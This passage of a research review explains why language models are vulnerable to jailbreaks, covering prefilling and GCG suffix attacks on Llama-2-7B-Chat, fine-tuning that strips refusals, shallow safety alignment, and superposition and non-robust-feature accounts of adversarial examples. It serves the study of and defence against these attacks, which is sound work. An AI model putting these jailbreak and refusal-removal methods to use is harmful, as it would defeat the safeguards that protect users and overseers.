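$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The whole answer has probability 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary testing. But if something makes the model start with $h_1$, the rest follows with probability 0.9.

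An attacker who controls the software running an open model can do this directly by prefilling, which means writing the first few tokens of the answer and letting the model continue. A GCG suffix raises the probability of an agreeable opening indirectly. Qi and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after training it further on what they call safety recovery examples. Each example starts with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

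| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, same 330 instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

On the original model, five prefilled tokens did about as well as a suffix on the same instructions, as expected if a suffix works mainly by changing the opening of the answer. But even 40 tokens of a harmful answer were not always enough, so the model's later predictions retained some safety.

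Recovery training almost stopped prefilling, but on the 330 instructions it only halved the success of GCG. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the training examples closely resembled prefilled answers and contained no suffixes. The gap may also mean that a suffix does more than produce an opening, as the knockout results with a supplied opening suggest. A prefilled opening changes only the beginning of the answer, while a suffix stays in the prompt, where it can counteract a refusal at any later point. After the extra training, judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, slightly less than the 51.8% before.

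Further training can also remove safety, most easily at the same early positions. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six gradient steps, and its predictions changed most at the first tokens. They then repeated the attack with a loss that strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised later ones. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. Protecting these few positions therefore preserved most of the model's refusals, which is stronger evidence that the positions matter than the KL measurements alone.

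*JailbreakScope*, published at USENIX Security 2026, found a related pattern in five models under seven jailbreak strategies, in which jailbreaks amplified the components that reinforce affirmative responses. GCG explicitly optimises for an affirmative response, but other attacks show the same tendency, which suggests that getting a model to agree is a common step in jailbreaking.

### Whether safety training has to be shallow

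Two papers argue that shallow effects come from the way models learn as well as from a lack of examples with late refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes them to models' tendency to continue an answer the way it began. Once a base model has started to refuse, it already predicts most of the remaining refusal well, so training on that text produces only small gradients at later positions. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the trained model then differs from the base model mainly up to some early cutoff. This account fits Qi and colleagues' experiment with forced refusal phrases, in which a few words made a base model much safer.

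*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the loss function. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so we would expect training to adjust them more strongly than late tokens, which affect little beyond their own prediction. This can't be a complete explanation, because models trained on ordinary text with the same kind of loss learn to predict late tokens well. The content of the safety examples must matter too.

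Later training methods have produced effects that reach deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better. Even the standard method had some effect well beyond the opening, so "shallow" is a matter of degree.

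However, a large divergence deep in an answer doesn't guarantee safety. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and reports high divergence from the base model throughout the response on safety data but little on general data. KL divergence measures how much predictions changed, not whether they became safer. A model that has learned to write a safety analysis would differ from its base model at many positions simply because the base model doesn't write such analyses.

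*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows that a decisive point can move instead of disappearing. Its model writes an assessment of the conversation, then a decision token, then its reply. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. The paper presents this as removing the single point that attackers exploit in shallow training. But when the researchers overwrote the decision token, they could make the reply safer or less safe, so it still depended heavily on that token. An attacker would have to influence the token through the assessment, which may well be harder than getting the model to start its reply with an agreeable word.

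The template tokens seem to stay important even in the middle of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn partway through harmful answers and trained probes on the activations there. The probes separated harmful from harmless answers much better at the inserted tokens than at the last token the model had generated, and the separation improved as the answer grew longer. Probes can't show whether a model uses this information, but Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse less often without the template tokens, which suggests that they normally use at least some of it. An inserted token can also attend to everything before it, including an adversarial suffix, so a suffix that dominates the original template tokens might dominate the inserted ones too. The growing answer would compete with the suffix for attention, and measuring dominance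 at successive insertion points would show how quickly the suffix's dominance declines.

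## Interference between features that share dimensions

A gibberish suffix can push a model's activations away from the refusal direction even though it contains nothing about refusing requests. One possible reason is that this direction overlaps with the directions of many unrelated features, so activating those features also changes how strongly the model represents refusal. Such overlaps are unavoidable in superposition, when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to study superposition and suggested that it could explain adversarial examples and arguably their transfer. Most later tests of this idea used toy networks and image classifiers.

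### How one feature changes the reading of another

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore store many more than $d$ features if their directions overlap slightly. Such overlap is hard to avoid at the output of a language model. For example, Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from an activation of 4,096 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

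Suppose that an activation $h$ is a sum of feature directions,

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ has length one and $a_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$. Since $v_j^{\top}v_j = 1$, the result is

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i).$$

The first term is feature $j$'s own activation. The sum is the interference, to which every other feature adds its activation multiplied by its overlap with feature $j$.

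On ordinary inputs the interference usually stays small, because few features are active at once. For example, 200 features might each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If five of them are active at strength 1, they shift the target's reading by at most 0.25. The network can filter this out by subtracting 0.3 from the reading and replacing any negative result with zero.

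An attacker can instead change all 200 features by 0.1 each. Each change shifts the reading by only 0.005. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, the shifts add up to $200 \times 0.005 = 1.0$, far above the threshold. With random signs, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is $\sqrt{200}\times 0.005 \approx 0.07$, which the threshold removes.

This is the same arithmetic as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with overlaps in place of weights. It also gives a reason why one perturbation might work on many inputs. The shift depends only on the changes and the overlaps, so the same changes move the reading by the same amount whatever else the input contains.

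How much the attacker gains from interference depends on how we measure the size of the change. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, changing the target feature moves the reading by 0.1, while changing the other 200 moves it by 1. If the limit is instead on the overall (Euclidean) length, the 200 changes together have length $0.1\sqrt{200} \approx 1.41$. A change of that length to the target feature alone would move the reading by 1.41, compared with 1 through interference. The attacker may still prefer interference, because adding the target feature to the input can change the right answer, while adding unrelated features need not.

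### Superposition and vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of $n$ feature values $x$ into $m$ numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

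When most features were present in most inputs, the networks gave one dimension to each of the $m$ most important features and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, the networks began to store more of them than they had dimensions. At first they stored the additional features in pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. If only one member of a pair is active, the reading of the other is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error. The arrangement fails when both are active, but this seldom happens with rare features. When features were rarer still, the networks packed them more tightly, for example as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Some overlaps were then positive, and the networks learned negative offsets to filter out the interference.

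An attacker can exploit these overlaps. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$, and only the first feature can change it. With superposition, they look more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, so other features can change it too. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They calculated the attacks from the weights instead of using a gradient search, because on very sparse inputs the ReLU held most outputs at zero, where the gradient is also zero.

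Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Setting the ReLU aside, geometry suggests why. If $n$ directions of length one point evenly around an $m$-dimensional space, the squared overlaps of any direction with all $n$ of them, itself included, add up to $n/m$. The best perturbation of length $\eta$ therefore moves a reading by

$$\eta\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_j^{\top}v_i)^2} = \eta\sqrt{n/m},$$

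and the squared error it causes grows in proportion to $n/m$.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this experiment to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying the chance that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%, and attacked them with a gradient step after adding a little noise. Networks trained on sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable to the attack.

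Gorton and Lewis then tested whether making networks robust reduces superposition. They trained a second set of networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given level of sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than the originals and stored fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis also compared one robust and one ordinary network in detail, and found that the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had tried something similar, but needed attacks 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely.

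Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the attacks, so the first experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the measured effect too small, because sparser inputs leave more outputs stuck at zero. The second experiment reduced superposition without changing how sparse the features were, and vulnerability fell again, which supports their argument.

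A network's vulnerability evidently depends on how its features overlap as well as on how many it stores per dimension. Vulnerability dropped noticeably in networks that had arranged their features in opposite pairs, and Gorton and Lewis leave the reason as an open question. The ReLU probably explains much of the drop. Raising one member of a pair pushes the reading of an inactive partner below zero, where the ReLU removes it. No third feature overlaps with either one, so small contributions cannot accumulate. The $n/m$ formula does not account for this effect because it leaves out the ReLU. The networks trained on attacks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

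### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues worked out which perturbation the overlaps favour. In their toy task, each input number counts as evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input $x$ to $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, with $m$ smaller than $k$, and gives class $c$ the score $z_c = w_c^{\top}h$. Because the labelling rule is simple, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after a perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

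To make the network choose a target class $t$ over the source class $s$, the attacker wants to raise $z_t - z_s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_t - w_s)^{\top}W_e\,\delta.$$

Among perturbations of a given length, the product is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the vector that multiplies it. The optimal perturbation of length $\epsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)}{\lVert W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)\rVert}.$$

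The perturbation changes each input number in proportion to $v_i^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which that input moves $h$, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions for the source and target classes. It also changes the evidence for a third class, unless that class's direction is perpendicular to $w_t - w_s$.

The paper gives a small example with three classes in two dimensions, where the network writes and reads each class along the same direction. Let class 1 have direction $(1,0)$, class 2 $(0,1)$ and class 3 $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the difference between the two directions is $(-1,1)$, and the optimal changes to the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio $-1:1:0$. If class 3 instead has direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the ratio becomes $-1:1:-1.41$. The largest change is now to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the source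 nor the target. This follows from the geometry of the class directions, though it would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues searched for attacks using projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. The perturbations it found closely matched those predicted by the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The similarity for random directions was about zero.

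This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In a linear network, $W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$ is the gradient of $z_t - z_s$, so a gradient search should find it whether or not the features overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

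Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the amount of overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. A network with ten classes in five dimensions still had 87.2% accuracy under attack, so crowding mattered more than the number of classes. Stevinson and colleagues also trained networks in which one class had to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

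### Why rotated networks share attacks

Two networks can have completely different activations and still be vulnerable to the same perturbation. Suppose that every direction in the second network is a rotated copy of the corresponding direction in the first. A matrix $Q$ with $Q^{\top}Q = I$ describes the rotation, so the second network has $QW_e$ in place of $W_e$ and $Qw_c$ in place of $w_c$. Its optimal perturbation points along

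$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^{\top}Q^{\top}Q(w_t-w_s) = W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

which is the optimal direction for the first network. The perturbation depends on the overlaps between directions, and rotation leaves those unchanged. Comparing the two networks neuron by neuron could therefore make them look unrelated.

This explains transfer only if separately trained networks arrive at similar overlaps. Elhage and colleagues suggested that correlations in the data could cause this. Features that often occur together also interfere often, so training should push them towards less harmful overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea by training networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data: one in which features occurred independently, one in which they occurred in linked pairs, and one in which the classes formed a circle and each tended to be active with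 its neighbours.

For networks with six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' sets of overlaps was 0.18 with independent features, 0.47 with linked pairs and 0.92 with the circle. Attacks transferred between networks 5%, 33% and 98% of the time, respectively.

The 5% result is as important as the 98% result because it shows that superposition can make attacks possible without making them transfer. All the networks in that condition used superposition and were vulnerable, but a perturbation made for one usually failed on another.

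The three conditions also differ in their data, so something about the more correlated data other than the similarity of the overlaps could have made transfer easier. A stricter test would compare pairs of networks within one condition, where pairs that happened to learn more similar overlaps should share more attacks. Linked pairs also constrained the overlaps much less in larger networks, raising their similarity only from 0.17 to 0.26 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions. Text contains far more correlations than the toy data, so language models plausibly learn some of the same overlaps, but the toy results aren't enough to tell how many.

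### Evidence from image classifiers

In a large network nobody knows the full list of features, so researchers can't measure superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. With the same number of features active at once, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because activations should be easier to reconstruct when they contain fewer overlapping features.

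Reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and activations might become easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis write that they know of no such alternative, but Shi and colleagues regard the possible confounds as untested. Bereska and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey also describes, estimated the number of features from how widely activity spreads across an autoencoder's entries. By that measure, training for robustness could increase the number of features when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but it reduced the number when the task was complex or capacity was limited. Both findings could be correct, because ImageNet, the dataset behind the ResNet18 results, is a hard task for a fairly small network. If so, robustness doesn't always require less superposition.

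Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that attacked images activated. With projected gradient descent, the average number in the last stage of ResNet18 rose from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack combined many features. With the fast gradient sign method, it rose only to 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also use more features for any unfamiliar activation, so the larger increase only suggests that the attack combines many features.

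Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the classifier's last layer, where the weights $w_c$ give the direction of each class $c$. Most of their experiments used vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They inserted a layer with $m$ dimensions just before the scores for the $k$ classes, and attacked the networks with projected gradient descent. For each successful attack, they compared the effect that the overlaps predict on each class's score, $w_c^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$, with the perturbation's effect on that score, estimated from the gradient at the original image. They left out the source class $s$ and the target class $t$, whose scores the attack changes by design. In one case, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse.

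The table shows the average correlation between the two lists for vision transformers trained on three image datasets.

| Dimensions per class ($m/k$) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The correlations are strongest in the most crowded networks, as the theory predicts. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend on CIFAR-10 while its accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so the trend doesn't depend on narrow layers making the classifier less accurate. The trend also appeared without an inserted layer when Stevinson and colleagues trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. The stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

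Part of the pattern follows from the design of the network, though, because all the class scores come from the same $m$ numbers. When $m$ is 2, an attack can move the activation in only two dimensions, and almost any movement that favours the target over the source will change the other scores roughly as predicted. The correlations show that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, but not that they made the attack possible.

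In vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, reducing the overlap between classes did little to stop attacks. Widening the last layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. In the toy task, by contrast, giving every class its own dimension stopped attacks completely. Stevinson and colleagues use the transformer results to argue that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability, because the wider networks were also more accurate on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. But the results also imply that overlap in the last layer wasn't the main weakness. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, as could something unrelated to superposition, such as brittle patterns that the networks learned from the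 data.

The shared geometry can also disappear. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly across runs, with similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, closer together. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy came close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied randomly between runs. They suggest that placing particular classes together doesn't help a network that rarely confuses any two. If so, shared overlaps in the last layer would explain less of the transfer between highly accurate classifiers.

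Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The toy experiments support the claim of sufficiency well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. But they acknowledge that they cannot measure how much it contributes, because they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed.

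### From image classifiers to token suffixes

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for interference in two small language models, GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features whose directions overlapped but whose descriptions had little in common. Steering a model along one feature made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap.

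To see whether ordinary text could do the same, they took snippets that strongly activated an interfering feature and placed them before a prompt. They chose features whose interference appeared in both small models, then tried the snippets on larger ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this brought words of the target type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens.

| Target words | Model | High-overlap text | Low-overlap text | Random text |
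|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Locations | Gemma 2 9B | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Locations | Llama 3.1 70B | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Science | Gemma 2 9B | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
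| Science | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

High-overlap text did better than random text in every row, but by at most 6 percentage points, and low-overlap text did even better in two rows. Gong and colleagues found no clear transfer for several other types of word. The snippets were ordinary, unoptimised text, so the experiment probably understates what an attacker could achieve through interference.

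It is also uncertain whether the features were unrelated. When Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for less obvious connections between overlapping features, at least one of them found a plausible link in 27.7% of 459,229 pairs. In a separate test, a model had to choose the more related of two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions, and it chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect real associations in text. For instance, features for Beethoven and for expressions of suffering might overlap because writers often mention his deafness. Models trained on similar text would share such an association even if they had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

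An attacker on the toy networks can adjust every feature separately, but an adversarial suffix is made of tokens, and each token activates many features at once. The attacker therefore can't choose 200 features and raise each by exactly 0.1. Still, a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{94}$ different strings, and the model's layers combine the tokens' features in complicated ways, so some strings may come close to the pattern the attacker needs.

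Interference is also less necessary for suffix attacks than for image attacks. Combining many tiny effects helps an attacker keep the change to an image small. The tokens of a suffix can instead strongly activate a few directly relevant features, such as ones for agreeing to a request, and these could suppress refusal without accidental overlaps. Ball and colleagues' finding that successful suffixes push activations away from the refusal direction is consistent with either explanation.

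Sparse autoencoders could help separate the two. If $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the autoencoder and $v$ is the refusal direction, the push of a suffix is

$$\Delta = \sum_i \big(a_i^{\text{base}} - a_i^{\text{suffix}}\big)\,v^{\top}f_i + r,$$

where $a_i^{\text{base}}$ and $a_i^{\text{suffix}}$ are the feature's activations without and with the suffix, and $r$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If interference causes the push, the sum should consist of many small terms from features unrelated to refusal. If the suffix acts on relevant features directly, a few large terms should account for most of it. Researchers would then have to suppress the features behind those terms and check whether the model refuses again.

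## Brittle but predictive patterns learned from data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explained adversarial perturbations by the patterns in the training data, whereas superposition explains them by how a network stores what it has learned. They argued that image datasets contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't notice. Classifiers learn to rely on these patterns because ordinary training rewards only accuracy. A small perturbation can then change a classifier's answer by altering such a pattern, while the picture looks the same to a person.

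### Robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. This is broader than a direction in activation space. How furry an image looks would count, whether or not a network represents it. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

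$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature has a correlation clearly above zero on ordinary data and loses or reverses it under attack.

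For a linear feature $f(x) = w^{\top}x$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can lower $y f(x)$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$, so the average of $y f(x)$ under the worst perturbation is $\rho - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Suppose two features both have $\rho = 0.6$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. If $w$ has length 0.2 for the first feature and 3 for the second, the first average falls to 0.5 and the second to $-0.9$, which means the second feature now points to the wrong class on average. Because every feature has variance one, a long $w$ belongs to a pattern that varies very little from one image to the next, but such a pattern can predict the label as well as a conspicuous one.

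### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with cats labelled as dogs, for example. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled images. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

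In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so every image of a given class received the same wrong label. The table shows percent accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

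The fixed rule is the harder test because a classifier that learns from visible shapes will get nearly everything wrong. If every cat in the training set is labeled "dog", for example, it will call the cats in the test set dogs. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 43.7% means the perturbations carried a good deal of information about the real classes.

They also ran the reverse experiment. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced the same response in a robust network's last hidden layer. This was meant to keep only the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier that did well on clean images and resisted perturbations. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

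This account predicts transfer. If the brittle patterns are properties of the data, two classifiers trained on separate samples of similar data will learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that alters a shared pattern will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images. But five architectures is a small sample, and other similarities to the ResNet-50 could produce the same trend.

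Ilyas and colleagues call the brittle patterns incomprehensible to humans, which may be too strong. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people asked to guess which label a computer would give an adversarial image did well above chance on most of the images tested.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average among images labelled "cat" is zero before the perturbation and 0.1 after it, so a classifier could learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It scored 23.5%, well above chance, after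 training on the random-label images, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule images. The fixed-rule result is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

Eric Wallace, who also led the 2019 work on universal triggers, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. For *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), he trained a network on CIFAR-10 only until it scored 63.1% on the test images. He then took the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelled them with its wrong answers and trained a second network on them alone. The second network scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test images, though its training data included no perturbed images or correct labels. Wallace concluded that both experiments were forms of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

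Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the description but not the objection. They argued that the new classifier can have a different architecture, so it must be copying features rather than weights, and copied features help on real images only if they are useful. For example, if the first network calls a horse on grass a frog, the second can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. This is a good answer, but it also shows that Wallace's experiment reveals little about brittleness, because a green background is plainly visible and wrong labels can teach a network both robust and non-robust features.

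The most informative objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten similarly trained ones. He then tested them on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them. The table compares them with perturbations from ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD); all figures are percentages. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images, scored first against the true labels and then against the labels the fixed rule would assign.

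| Perturbation | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | True labels | Fixed-rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, limit on total length | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total length | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their target almost every time, but they hardly transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real classes. It learned to attach the wrong label to the visible object. Even with ordinary PGD, the visible object influenced the network more than the perturbation did when the limit applied to each pixel.

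Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so overfitting alone caused the weakness. He also objected that the formal definition of non-robust features is empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

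Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing bugs in models would not be enough to remove the problem, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the dataset is the only cause. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful. That seems right, but Nakkiran selected his perturbations for having no effect on similar networks, so their failure to transfer is partly built in. The new network's failure to learn from them is stronger support for the link, because he did not select for it.

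### Word patterns in text classifiers

Text makes it easier to check whether an attack exploits a pattern in the data, because researchers can count words. Wallace and colleagues did this with their universal triggers, short strings that change a classifier's answer on many inputs. One of their tasks was natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The models learned from SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs.

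A single negative word at the start of the hypothesis cut the accuracy of three natural language inference models from about 90% to 0.5% or less on pairs where the right answer was entailment. Wallace and colleagues had searched for trigger words using only two of these models. The third, which used a different type of word embedding, lost 90.25 percentage points on average across the five best triggers, slightly more than the other two. Triggers also worked on a sentiment classifier, even though the search excluded words that express sentiment. Adding three words to the front of each film review lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1% on positive reviews, and a different three lowered it from 86.6% to 23.6% on negative ones.

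SNLI has known artefacts, meaning accidental correlations between words in the hypothesis and the label. Pointwise mutual information measures them:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of pairs containing a certain word are. The value for that word is then $\log(0.9/0.333)$, or about 1. The trigger words ranked near the top by this measure, and the most effective one ranked first.

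Wallace and colleagues then skipped the gradient search and used the words with the highest values for contradiction as triggers. Three of these words cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. Two of the three have no logical connection to contradiction. This is unusually direct evidence for the data-based account, because counting words in the training set was enough to predict a working attack.

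The artefacts may also explain why the triggers rarely changed other answers to entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap with every premise.

Word counts explained much less in SQuAD, a test where models find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Some trigger words often appeared next to answers of the right type, as "because" does for "why" questions, but others never did. The best of 20 triggers made from highly correlated words did only slightly better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer by itself. Reducing each question to its question word raised the success rate of the original triggers to between 96% and 100%. The models therefore seem to have relied on a match between the question word and the type of answer, which counting single words doesn't fully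 capture.

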